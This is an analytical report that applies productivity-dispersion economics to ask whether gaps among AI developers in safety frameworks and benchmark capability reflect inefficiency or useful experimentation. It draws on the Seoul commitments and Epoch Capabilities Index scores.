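# Differences in capability and safety practice among AI developers: inefficiency or useful search?

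## The question and the two readings

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models differ widely in what their models can do and in how they manage the risks. Economists find similar differences in other industries, where some producers get far more out of the same workers and machines than others, and they have two broad explanations. A wide gap may be a sign of inefficiency, in which something stops good methods from reaching the firms that lack them. Or it may be a by-product of useful search, in which firms try different things because nobody yet knows what works, and some firms turn out to be wrong.

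Why some AI developers lag far behind others affects what should be done about it. An official must decide whether to make the laggards catch up, a board member at one of them must decide whether to copy the leader, and an outside evaluator must say whether a poor result reflects neglect or a different method. If the gap comes from inefficiency, closing it spreads methods that already work. But closing it early, if it comes from search, commits the whole industry to whichever method happens to be ahead that year.

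### Developers and terms

The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, ranked nine AI developers on safety in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. This report uses those nine as its main cases. Five are American: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Mistral is French, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are Chinese. Mistral and the three Chinese developers release open models, which anyone can download and modify, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop closed ones.

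*Dispersion* is the spread of a measured quantity across developers at one time. At the end of 2025, for example, Anthropic had a public policy on severe risks and DeepSeek had none. A *distortion* is anything that keeps resources or practices from going where they would do most good, such as a barrier, a missing incentive or withheld information: a developer that discovers a way past safety filters and tells nobody leaves its rivals open to the same attack. *Search* is the trying of different approaches by different firms when nobody yet knows which is best. xAI leans on numerical test scores to decide when a model has become dangerous, for instance, while Microsoft relies on descriptions in words, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

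*Diffusion* is the spread of a technique or practice from the firm that first used it to others, as when one laboratory publishes a training method and its competitors adopt it. *Selection* is the growth of some firms and the shrinking or exit of others, as when a developer whose models sell badly lays off researchers and a more successful rival hires them. Both can narrow a gap between firms, but the laggards improve under diffusion and shrink or exit under selection. An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. If someone uses an image generator to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, the harm to the classmate does not appear in the developer's accounts.

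### What each reading predicts

On the inefficiency reading, lagging developers would do better with the leaders' methods, but a distortion keeps them from getting or wanting those methods. Nothing in this reading makes the distortion go away by itself. If nobody intervenes, the gap should last as long as the distortion does, and it may widen as the leaders build on their advantage. Removing the distortion should narrow the gap.

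The search reading implies a different time path, in which the gap grows at first and later shrinks without help. It grows because a new technology opens many possible routes, and firms enter and place different bets that pay off unequally. It should then shrink as competitors copy what worked and the firms that bet badly lose ground or leave. In *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, Cunningham, Foster and colleagues examined a similar hypothesis, that innovation brings a surge of start-ups, experimentation raises dispersion, and a shakeout then lowers dispersion and raises productivity growth. They found support for it in US manufacturing data, especially in high-tech industries.

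Under their hypothesis, productivity growth across the whole industry may fall while firms are still experimenting, even as the spread between firms widens. An official who looked at the industry in those years would see laggards dropping back and little overall progress, which is also what inefficiency looks like. The two readings can be told apart only later, when a gap due to search begins to close and one due to a distortion does not. Economists have built formal models and tests because a single snapshot cannot show which reading is correct.

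Both readings already appear in discussions of AI safety, sometimes together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the evidence with advisers from 30 countries, says that developers' safety policies vary because the field is young. It suggests that this variety makes coordination and common standards harder, but might also reveal over time which approaches work best. Mistral responded to its last place in the July 2026 ranking by saying that the think tank's framework did not suit its way of developing models. Outsiders cannot tell from the ranking alone whether this was a fair description of a different approach or an excuse for doing less.

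### Large gaps are ordinary

Productivity varies widely even among plants in the same manufacturing industry, which is a reason not to assume too quickly that a wide gap between firms means something has gone wrong. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compared plants within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries by total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of all measured inputs (labour, capital and materials). On average, the gap in the logarithm of productivity between plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 0.651, so the more productive plant made almost twice as much (e^0.651 ≈ 1.92) from the same measured inputs. Many industries had wider gaps, and Syverson cites work on China and India that put the average ratio above five to one.

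These leads last for years but shrink. In the studies that Syverson surveys, a plant keeps roughly 60 to 80 per cent of its productivity advantage from one year to the next, which leaves between about a twelfth and a third of the original lead after five years. He also reports that selection favours more productive businesses, which are more likely to survive, and that this is one of the most reliable findings in the field.

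The productivity gap between US manufacturing plants has not narrowed, even though leading plants lose their advantage, others move up, and weak ones close. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) compares output per hour at the 75th and 25th percentiles in 86 industries from 1987 to 2021. With plants weighted by hours worked, the average ratio rose from about 2.1 to about 2.6. This may be because distortions have accumulated or because new waves of innovation keep arriving before the last one has settled, and in either case the gap can't be relied on to close by a particular date.

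The manufacturing evidence establishes that a two-to-one difference between competitors is unremarkable, so the size of a gap is weak grounds for calling it a failure. But the figure of 1.92 can't be applied to AI, because a percentile means little among nine developers and a model's test score doesn't measure output per unit of input. The figure also doesn't identify a cause. Total factor productivity is the part of output that observable inputs don't explain, and Syverson calls such a residual a measure of ignorance.

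### Safety frameworks

Much of what outsiders know about developers' safety practice comes from *safety frameworks*, which are developers' published policies on how they will assess and manage severe risks from their models. They most often cover help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

Most frameworks rely on conditional promises. The developer picks a threat and sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make the threat real. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background who want to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The developer then tests its models, typically before release and sometimes also during training. If a model comes close to the threshold, the developer promises to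 add safeguards by limiting who can use the model, tightening security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and in the extreme case halting release or development.

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of that policy, up to version 3.4, so one developer has been revising its own approach all along. (Frequent revision fits learning from experience. It fits the loosening of inconvenient promises too.)

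The practice became an international promise on 21 May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks if they had not already done so, according to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and METR counts four more. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, and Bengio and colleagues note that over half of those came in 2025.

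The nine developers divide unevenly into those that have published a framework and those that have not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral and Zhipu among the signatories that had not yet published one. In December 2025, Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud division had no public framework.

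| Developer | Signed at Seoul, May 2024 | Public framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No |

DeepSeek's case is more complicated than the table shows. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes how DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, seven months after Seoul. The wording closely resembled that of the Seoul commitments, with promises to test models for severe threats and to be open about what they can do. This looks like diffusion across a border, but the wording had spread further than the practice, since DeepSeek still had no public framework a year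 later.

METR reviewed 12 published frameworks. All 12 describe safeguards for release, but only eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. Some of this variety is plausibly search. For example, a developer could learn something by comparing xAI's scores with Microsoft's descriptions. A missing stopping rule is harder to regard as an experiment, because nobody learns much from its absence until a developer has gone ahead with a model it should have stopped.

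### Private gain and external harm

The capability gap and the safety gap differ in who bears the losses from lagging behind. A developer that builds a better model sells more of it. Customers get part of the benefit, but the developer earns enough to have a strong reason to catch up when it falls behind. If it stays behind, it probably faces an obstacle it cannot remove or has made a bet that has not succeeded.

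Developers profit less reliably from safety practice than from capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the next edition of the international report, treat the problem as a market failure. Many harms from AI systems fall on third parties, and when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, a company has less reason to spend money on preventing it. They give the example of intimate images made without consent, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. The developer bears the cost of caution immediately, since a company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

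This weakens the search reading where it relies on selection. Productive plants tend to survive in a market because productivity raises their own profits. Careful AI developers would survive in the same way only if care raised their profits too. Where it doesn't, a bad practice can persist or even spread, even if every firm involved is competently pursuing its own interest.

The asymmetry is a matter of degree, however. Business customers want reliable models, a scandal damages a developer's reputation, and courts may make it pay for some harms, though Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing liability law suits AI. Private interest also does not reliably predict what developers neglect. A study cited in the 2025 edition found that, among earlier voluntary promises, companies did best on marking AI-made content and worst on securing model weights, even though the weights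 are a developer's most valuable property.

Capability also has externalities. A stronger model may help attackers as well as customers, so a developer that catches up on capability but not on safeguards can add to the harm to others. An official could therefore conclude that a single developer's safety gap needs intervention but its capability gap does not.

### The order of the judgement

Judging any particular gap starts with deciding what evidence would point to inefficiency and what would point to search. Otherwise, people fit whatever number they find to the reading they already prefer.

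Safety practice is hard to measure because outsiders mostly see documents. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the releases, but the companies may have run other tests in private. Documents can also mislead in the opposite direction. The study that found no frameworks at three Chinese developers also rated Chinese firms as more accountable than Western ones on some points, because national rules require them to label AI-made content and report incidents.

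The next step is to identify the cause of the gap, since a developer that lacks computing power needs a different remedy from one that lacks interest. The step after that is to assess how much damage a failed experiment would do and to whom. A firm with a badly designed chatbot loses customers, but strangers could die if a safeguard against biological weapons is badly designed. The last step is to choose whether to leave the gap alone, help knowledge spread, or require a minimum of every developer.

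## How economists tell waste from experiment

The size of a gap between firms does not reveal its cause, so economists study possible causes and what happens to the firms afterwards. Some ask whether workers and machines would earn more at a different firm. Others follow industries for years to see whether wide gaps come before growth. The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment in Indian textile mills, where researchers gave lagging firms better methods for free and tracked the results.

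### Unequal returns

Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, gave economists a way to measure differences among firms as inefficiency. (Economists usually cite the paper as 2009, the year it appeared in a journal.) Their method starts from the *marginal revenue product* of an input, the extra revenue a firm would earn from one more unit of it.

They give the example of two firms with identical technology. One has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state bank, while the other pays a high rate to informal lenders. Suppose the rates are 5 and 15 per cent. Each firm invests until the return on its last investment just covers the interest, so the last 100 rupees of capital earns 5 rupees a year at the connected firm and 15 at the other. Moving 100 rupees from the connected firm to the other would add about 10 rupees a year to output,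 although neither firm had improved.

Hsieh and Klenow call whatever separates the two firms a *wedge*, which is a distortion expressed as a tax or subsidy. In their model a firm's profit is

profit = (1 − τ_Y)PY − wL − (1 + τ_K)RK

where P is the price of the firm's product, Y the quantity it makes, w the wage, L the labour it hires, R the cost of using a unit of capital and K the amount of capital. The wedge τ_Y works like a tax on output (a legal limit on the firm's size would have this effect), and τ_K makes capital dearer relative to labour. Either wedge is negative for a firm with a subsidy. If τ_Y is 0.2, the firm keeps 80 per cent of its revenue, so it stops hiring while the last worker still brings in 25 per cent more than the wage. A firm without the wedge would have gone on hiring.

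In this model, firms can differ in technical efficiency without any waste. Hsieh and Klenow separate physical productivity (TFPQ), the quantity a firm makes from a given bundle of capital and labour, from revenue productivity (TFPR), which is TFPQ multiplied by the firm's price. Suppose one firm has twice the TFPQ of another, neither faces a wedge, and buyers switch between products as readily as Hsieh and Klenow assume. The better firm then attracts four times the inputs and makes eight times the output, but must halve its price to sell it all. Its revenue is therefore four times as high, so revenue per unit of input is the same at both firms, and moving a worker from one to the other would gain nothing.

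Computing power is wasted when extra chips go to a company that gains little from them, while a company that would gain more cannot get them. A gap in what two AI developers get from the same computing power therefore does not prove waste in this sense.

### The cost of a spread in returns

Hsieh and Klenow derive a simple formula for the loss when the logarithms of TFPQ and TFPR across firms follow a joint bell curve:

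log TFP = log TFP_e − (σ/2) × var(log TFPR)

TFP is the industry's actual total factor productivity, and TFP_e is what it would be if every firm had the same marginal revenue products. var(log TFPR) is the variance of log revenue productivity across firms, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between firms' products. With σ = 3, a firm that raises its price by 1 per cent relative to its rivals sells about 3 per cent less.

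In India in 1994, the plant at the 75th percentile had 2.2 times the TFPR of the plant at the 25th, and the logarithm of 2.2 is 0.79. On a bell curve those percentiles are 1.35 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is about 0.58 and the variance about 0.34. With σ = 3, the formula gives a loss of 1.5 × 0.34 = 0.51. Productivity is then e^−0.51, or 60 per cent, of what it could be, and equalising returns would raise it by about 67 per cent. The same steps with the American ratio of 1.7 give a gain of about 26 per cent.

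Hsieh and Klenow calculated their main estimates plant by plant. The potential gains were larger than under the bell curve, at 128 per cent for India in 1994 and 43 per cent for the United States in 1997, partly because real industries have more extreme plants than a bell curve implies. They doubted that the United States was losing so much. Errors in the records and the cost of adjusting a factory can create apparent gaps in any country, so they used the United States as a benchmark. They estimated that narrowing the spread to the American level would gain India 40–60 per cent and China 30–50 per cent. According to Klenow (2022), these gains equal roughly a third of the gap in manufacturing TFP between India and the United States, and half of the gap between China and the United States.

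The method's weak point is that nobody observes a wedge directly. Hsieh and Klenow infer wedges from each plant's wage bill, capital and revenue, so anything else that makes revenue per unit of input (TFPR) vary also counts as a distortion. Some of the variation does look like real distortion. State-owned plants in China had 41 per cent lower TFPR than private domestic ones, as if subsidies were keeping unprofitable plants open. But ownership, age, size and region together explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in TFPR in China and less than 5 per cent in India, so most of the measured waste has no identified cause.

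The estimates also depend heavily on σ, which Hsieh and Klenow set at the low end of the range in earlier research. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases the estimate for India under full equalisation from 128 to 230 per cent. The ranking of the three countries is more credible than the size of any one loss.

### Firms that learn how good they are

Jovanovic (1982), in *Selection and the Evolution of Industry*, set out to explain why small firms grow faster than large ones and also fail more often. In his theory, firms do not know how efficient they are when they open and find out by operating. Hopenhayn describes the mechanism as a series of random draws around each firm's own average, which the firm does not know. A firm that has a good year may be efficient or just lucky. Firms that keep doing well expand, and firms with a run of poor results shrink and eventually close.

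An official could not have closed the gap at the start, because the necessary information did not exist until the firms had traded for a while. In this theory, a firm's underlying efficiency is fixed, so weak firms never become good ones, and the gap narrows because they leave. The theory therefore supports selection but does not support diffusion. This limitation matters in an industry where laggards rarely close.

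The sequence of entry, experiment and shakeout goes back to Gort and Klepper (1982), who used business registers to follow firms after 46 product innovations, including the electric shaver and the windscreen wiper. *Chaos Before Order* (Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues) notes that industries responded slowly and that the delay varied considerably between products. Gort and Klepper tracked firms' entry and exit, but they did not examine whether productivity gaps widened and then narrowed.

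### Entry, then dispersion, then growth

Foster, Grim and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation, Productivity Dispersion, and Productivity Growth*, looked for that pattern across the US private sector. Their data cover about six million firms a year and include revenue for over 80 per cent of them from 1996 to 2013. They measured productivity as real revenue per employee, and dispersion as the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles within an industry. They had no direct measure of innovation, so they used the rate at which new firms start up as a stand-in.

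They divided the years into three-year periods and estimated how an industry's start-up rate in one period related to its dispersion and productivity growth in the next two. The estimates account for lasting differences between industries and for conditions that affect all industries at once, such as a recession, so they show whether an unusual burst of entry in an industry is followed by unusual dispersion or productivity growth. The table gives the estimated effects of a rise in entry, and "n.s." marks those too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

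| Effect of a rise in entry | High-tech industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion, next period | +0.93 | +0.56 |
| Dispersion, period after that | −0.79 (n.s.) | −0.08 (n.s.) |
| Productivity growth, next period | −0.52 (n.s.) | −0.79 |
| Productivity growth, period after that | +1.14 | +0.87 |

Gaps between firms widened after new firms entered, and growth sped up a period later. Both effects were larger in high-tech industries, where firms presumably innovate more. The search interpretation requires the gaps to narrow again afterwards, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that they did.

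The manufacturing study, which all four researchers later wrote with Cunningham and Pabilonia, has better evidence on this point. It uses total factor productivity in 86 industries over two-year periods. In the 16 high-tech industries, when the rate at which new plants opened rose by one percentage point, dispersion grew 2.9 percentage points faster in the next period and 4.6 points slower in the one after. Both effects are statistically significant. Productivity growth first fell by 0.7 points and then rose by 0.6, though the rise is not significant on its own. In the other 70 industries, the team found little connection between plant openings and dispersion in total factor productivity.

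The result is somewhat fragile, and Cunningham and colleagues call their findings suggestive. When they counted new firms instead of new plants, the later narrowing was significant but the initial widening no longer was. The pattern also doesn't hold in every industry. Semiconductor makers had high entry in the early 1990s and rapidly growing dispersion between 1997 and 2003, but among computer makers dispersion did not visibly follow entry.

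American high-tech industry after 2000 is harder to explain as search. Productivity gaps between firms widened faster, even though entry fell and productivity growth slowed, and the gaps should have closed as the experiments of the 1990s ended. Foster and colleagues cite research by Decker and others which found that, after 2000, productive firms became less likely to grow and unproductive ones less likely to shrink or close. This is consistent with something having begun to obstruct selection. Gaps that opened through search in the 1990s may have persisted through distortion in the next decade. If so, a classification of the industry made in 1999 would have been wrong by 2005.

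### Reforms that widen gaps

Brown, Dinlersoz and Earle (2016), in *Productivity Dispersion*, found that removing barriers widened productivity gaps between firms in two very different settings, whereas it should have narrowed them if the gaps were mostly waste. They attribute this to two effects of making it cheaper to start a firm. More competition drives out the weakest firms, which narrows the gaps, but more people start firms based on uncertain ideas, which widens them. Theory does not determine which effect is larger, and the gaps and average productivity can rise together.

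They first examined US manufacturers of telephone equipment. AT&T had required customers to attach only its own equipment to its network, and regulators and courts removed the restriction in stages from the late 1960s. Between 1972 and 1997, the industry's ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile productivity rose from about 2.0 to 2.5, while productivity dispersion in US manufacturing as a whole fell slightly.

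They then followed manufacturing in six countries that moved from central planning towards markets: Hungary, Romania, Lithuania, Georgia, Russia and Ukraine. The three with records from the 1980s (Hungary, Russia and Ukraine) had about the same dispersion under planning as the United States. Brown and colleagues think this is because planners widened the gaps between firms by keeping bad ones alive but narrowed them by discouraging experiment, and the two effects cancelled out. An economist looking only at dispersion could not have told a planned economy from a market one.

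Exit rates could distinguish waste from experiment. In Hungary between 1986 and 1989, 4.6 per cent of firms in the bottom two-fifths by productivity closed, against 4.3 per cent in the top two-fifths, so productivity made almost no difference to survival. Between 2001 and 2004 the rates were 16.4 and 11.6 per cent. Less productive firms had become more likely to close than productive ones, while the spread of productivity across firms had widened.

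Dispersion rose in all six countries after reform, and it rose soonest in Hungary, which reformed fastest. It later levelled off in some countries and fell in others. Countries with wider dispersion also had faster productivity growth afterwards. Because the reforms cut subsidies and lowered barriers to entry at the same time, Brown and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed. They also measured productivity by revenue, so part of the wider spread may reflect firms' prices. Even so, the evidence is strong enough to rule out treating a widening gap as a sign of failed policy. It may also bear on a result that surprised Hsieh and Klenow, whose measure of waste in India got worse between 1987 and 1994 although many reforms had begun in the late 1980s.

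Unequal returns can be efficient even inside a single company. Kehrig and Vincent (2025), in *Good Dispersion, Bad Dispersion*, found that most of the spread in marginal revenue products lies between plants of the same firm. A company that finds outside finance expensive may pool its own cash and modernise its plants one at a time. Returns then differ between its plants at any given moment, but the company has avoided costly borrowing. Kehrig and Vincent show that making it easier to move money within a firm can raise both output and dispersion. However, they see less room for good dispersion in emerging economies such as India and China. This makes the difference in waste between those economies and rich ones look larger than before.

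Foster and colleagues describe Hsieh and Klenow's benchmark, in which returns should be equal across firms, as a knife-edge case. It requires that doubling a firm's inputs exactly doubles its output, that a given percentage change in price always has the same percentage effect on sales, and that firms can hire and invest without adjustment costs. If any of these conditions fails, revenue productivity will vary between firms even without a distortion. Hsieh and Klenow compare India and China with the United States, which removes the part of this variation that all countries share but leaves in whatever is particular to India or China.

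### How much disagreement is worth having

*An analytical model of Disequilibrium and decentralized productive Exploration* (Solferino, 2026) formalizes the problem of how much dispersion is useful, given that it has both drawbacks and benefits. In the model, firms choose where to put their resources, but they can't observe the best place, θ, which changes over time. Each firm sees a noisy signal of θ and makes its own random errors in interpreting it, so firms never settle on one belief. A firm's loss is the square of the distance between its choice and θ.

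Averaged over all firms, that loss has two parts. One is the squared distance between the average choice and θ, and the other is v, the variance of the firms' choices. Solferino adds a benefit from variety and drops the part that does not depend on v, which leaves the welfare equation

W(v) = −v + γΩ(v)

Here W is welfare, Ω(v) is the economy's gain from decentralised experiment, which rises with dispersion v, and γ is the weight on that gain. More dispersion raises welfare as long as the weighted gain per extra unit, γΩ′(v), is greater than the loss, which is 1 (Ω′ is the rate at which Ω rises). If γ = 1 and Ω(v) = √v, for example, welfare is highest at v = 0.25. Firms are too much alike below that point and waste too much on bad choices above it.

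Solferino's equation helps organise the argument but can't settle it, because Solferino assumes the benefit of dispersion instead of deriving it. No firm in the model discovers anything or learns from another firm's attempt. Solferino puts the term γΩ(v) directly into the definition of output, so the conclusion that some dispersion is desirable depends on how large one assumes that term to be.

One of the formal results also needs a stronger condition than the paper states. Solferino claims that some positive amount of dispersion is always best if Ω′(0) is above zero and Ω eventually flattens out, but γΩ′(0) has to be above 1. With γ = 0.5 and Ω(v) = log(1 + v), the stated conditions hold, but the loss from a small initial amount of dispersion is about twice the gain, so the best amount is zero.

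γ is most plausibly large when other firms can see how an experiment turned out. If ten firms each try a different method and publish the results, each firm learns the results of all ten while running only one experiment. If they all keep their results private, each firm, including the nine that chose badly, learns only about its own method.

### Better methods that firms leave unused

Hsieh and Klenow's formula measures the loss from inputs being at the wrong firms. A firm can also be inefficient because it uses a worse method than one already available. This lowers its TFPQ, which the formula does not count as a loss. The omission matters for AI developers because many of the gaps between them are gaps in method.

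In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested this directly on large textile firms near Mumbai. They paid consultants to spend a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the experiment. At a randomly chosen group of plants, the consultants then stayed four more months to help managers adopt routine practices, such as recording quality defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. Because the choice was random, any later difference between the groups was not simply a result of better owners having sought advice.

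Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years their owners had expanded into additional plants. The practices that raised profits had been available all along. Bloom and colleagues concluded that lack of information was the main reason owners had not used them. Owners had not heard of some practices and did not believe that others would be profitable in their own mills. Competition had not driven out the badly run firms, because limits on managers' time kept the better-run firms from expanding enough to take their business.

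The experiment covered only 17 firms in one industry, and the practices were decades old and well understood elsewhere. It shows that a profitable method can go unused for years without any tax, subsidy or legal barrier. It is weaker evidence about a young industry where people still disagree about which methods are better. Management seems to matter in richer countries too, though as one cause among several. Foster and colleagues cite a US survey in which differences in management practice explained about a fifth of the productivity gap between plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles.

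### Five tests

This research suggests five things to check about a particular gap, each of which can mislead when taken alone. Stable ranks may mean that a barrier protects the leaders, but Jovanovic's theory also predicts them once firms have learned how good they are. They are evidence of inefficiency mainly where the technology is still changing and old advantages should be wearing off. If laggards catch up, economists can check whether a barrier fell just beforehand, since that would suggest the gap was inefficient until then.

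Whether firms exit the market helps tell waste from experiment only when the practice in question affects their own profits. Productivity affected firms' profits in Hungary, but safety practice often has no such effect.

Search is more useful when others can observe the results. Firms that hide their results may be experimenting in good faith, but the industry learns little from them, and a disclosure policy could help without requiring anyone to change method. The remaining test is a direct check for a cause, so it should carry the most weight when the evidence is good. That evidence has to show that the practice would work at the lagging firm, as the Indian experiment did, and not only that it worked for the leader.

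| Test | If the gap is inefficiency | If the gap is useful search |
|---|---|---|
| Do ranks change? | The same firms stay ahead for as long as the distortion lasts | Ranks move while firms are trying different methods, then settle |
| Do laggards catch up? | They stay behind until someone removes the distortion | They copy what worked, or they shrink and leave |
| Do entry and exit follow performance? | Weak firms survive, and good ones struggle to enter or grow | New firms enter, the better ones grow and the worse ones close |
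| Can others observe the results? | Firms hide or never measure results, so others repeat their mistakes | Results become visible, and rivals change course because of them |
| Does a known better practice stay unused for lack of incentive or information? | Yes, and firms adopt it when they get the incentive or the information | No: firms still have good reason to disagree about which practice is better |

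## Measuring the capability gap

Checking whether lagging developers catch up requires a measure of capability that stays comparable for years. A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with scored answers, rarely lasts that long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs the index independently, but Google DeepMind, one of the ranked companies, funded the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some Google DeepMind researchers helped write it.

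### How the index works

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. If some students sat both exams, their results show which was harder, and the examiners can then put everyone on one scale. Models that have taken several benchmarks provide the same link. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

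expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope measures how fast scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, are two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13.

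Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. It uses no information about a model's developer, release date or computing power. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to enter the index, and each ECI has a 90 per cent interval.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. At that rate, an 8-point lead corresponds to a time horizon about three times as long.

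*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing of the scale comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, so a 10-point gap in one part of the scale may not reflect the same difference in capability as a 10-point gap in another. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 140.5 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 144.7 in its May 2026 table, although the model was the same. A comparison between two developers therefore needs both scores from the same edition.

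### Points and months

The *gap in points* is the difference between the best score and the laggard's score on a given date. The *lag in months* is how long before that date the best score was at the laggard's level.

Kimi K2.6, an open (or "open-weight") model, shows how to calculate both. Moonshot, a Chinese developer outside this report's nine, released it on 20 April 2026. In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, it scores 151.6 and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scores 159.35, a gap of 7.8 points. The lag is the time since the frontier passed 151.6. The frontier had stayed at about 150 from the release of GPT-5 until 18 November 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. On 28 May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was a little over six months behind.

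Different events change the gap and the lag. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and widened the gap from 6.1 to 7.8 points. It did not change the lag, because the date on which the frontier passed 151.6 was still 18 November. The lag grows by a day every day until the laggard releases a better model. It depends only on which of two models scores higher, so the objection about the spacing of the scale does not apply to it.

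A small difference in scores can still change the lag substantially, because the frontier moves in jumps. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scores 149.94, just under GPT-5's 150, so its lag is counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Another tenth of a point would have shortened the lag by at least two months. This is a good reason to allow for some error when deciding whether a laggard has caught up, and that allowance explains an apparent contradiction in Epoch AI's best-known estimate.

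### Why 8 points became four months

Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards report in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points, or about four months, since January 2026. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months.

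Most of the mismatch comes from a tolerance that Epoch AI applied to the lag in months but not to the gap in points. It calculated the gap in points by subtracting one score from the other. For the lag in months, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as matching an earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these refits, so an open model could match a leader that was probably better. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

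GPT-5.2 Pro led with a score of 154.2 until 5 February 2026. If Kimi K2.6 beat it in 5 per cent of the refits, the lag on 28 May would be measured from 5 February and would be less than four months, but the gap would still be 7.8 points.

The remaining month or so is probably due to the jumps between successive leaders' scores. When a laggard's score falls between those of two successive leaders, its lag is counted from the later leader's release date. A smooth trend line would have passed the same score earlier and so given a longer lag. Six months is the better single estimate for open models in early 2026, though a lag as short as four months is still consistent with the data.

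### The gaps in 2026

The table gives one leading model for each of seven companies, with scores from Epoch AI's table of May 2026.

| Company | Model | Released (2026) | ECI | 90% interval | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 | 3.2 |
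| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 | 4.2 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 7.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 20 April | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 | 9.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 | 9.4 |

There is less doubt about who is ahead than the heavily overlapping intervals suggest, because part of the error is common to all the models. Epoch AI therefore compares the models pair by pair within each refit. The order of the Chinese companies is uncertain, and so is the order of the three companies just behind OpenAI. The gap between OpenAI and the Chinese companies is more certain.

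DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April, had no score yet, and its predecessor V3.2 had 146.5. xAI's Grok 4 shows why a capability gap should be reported with a date. When xAI released it in July 2025, it scored 147.4, about level with OpenAI's o3, but by May 2026 it was 12 points behind the leader. Mistral was already well behind in 2025. In Epoch AI's table from the end of that year, Mistral Medium 3 scored 12 points less than o3, which had come out three weeks before Medium 3.

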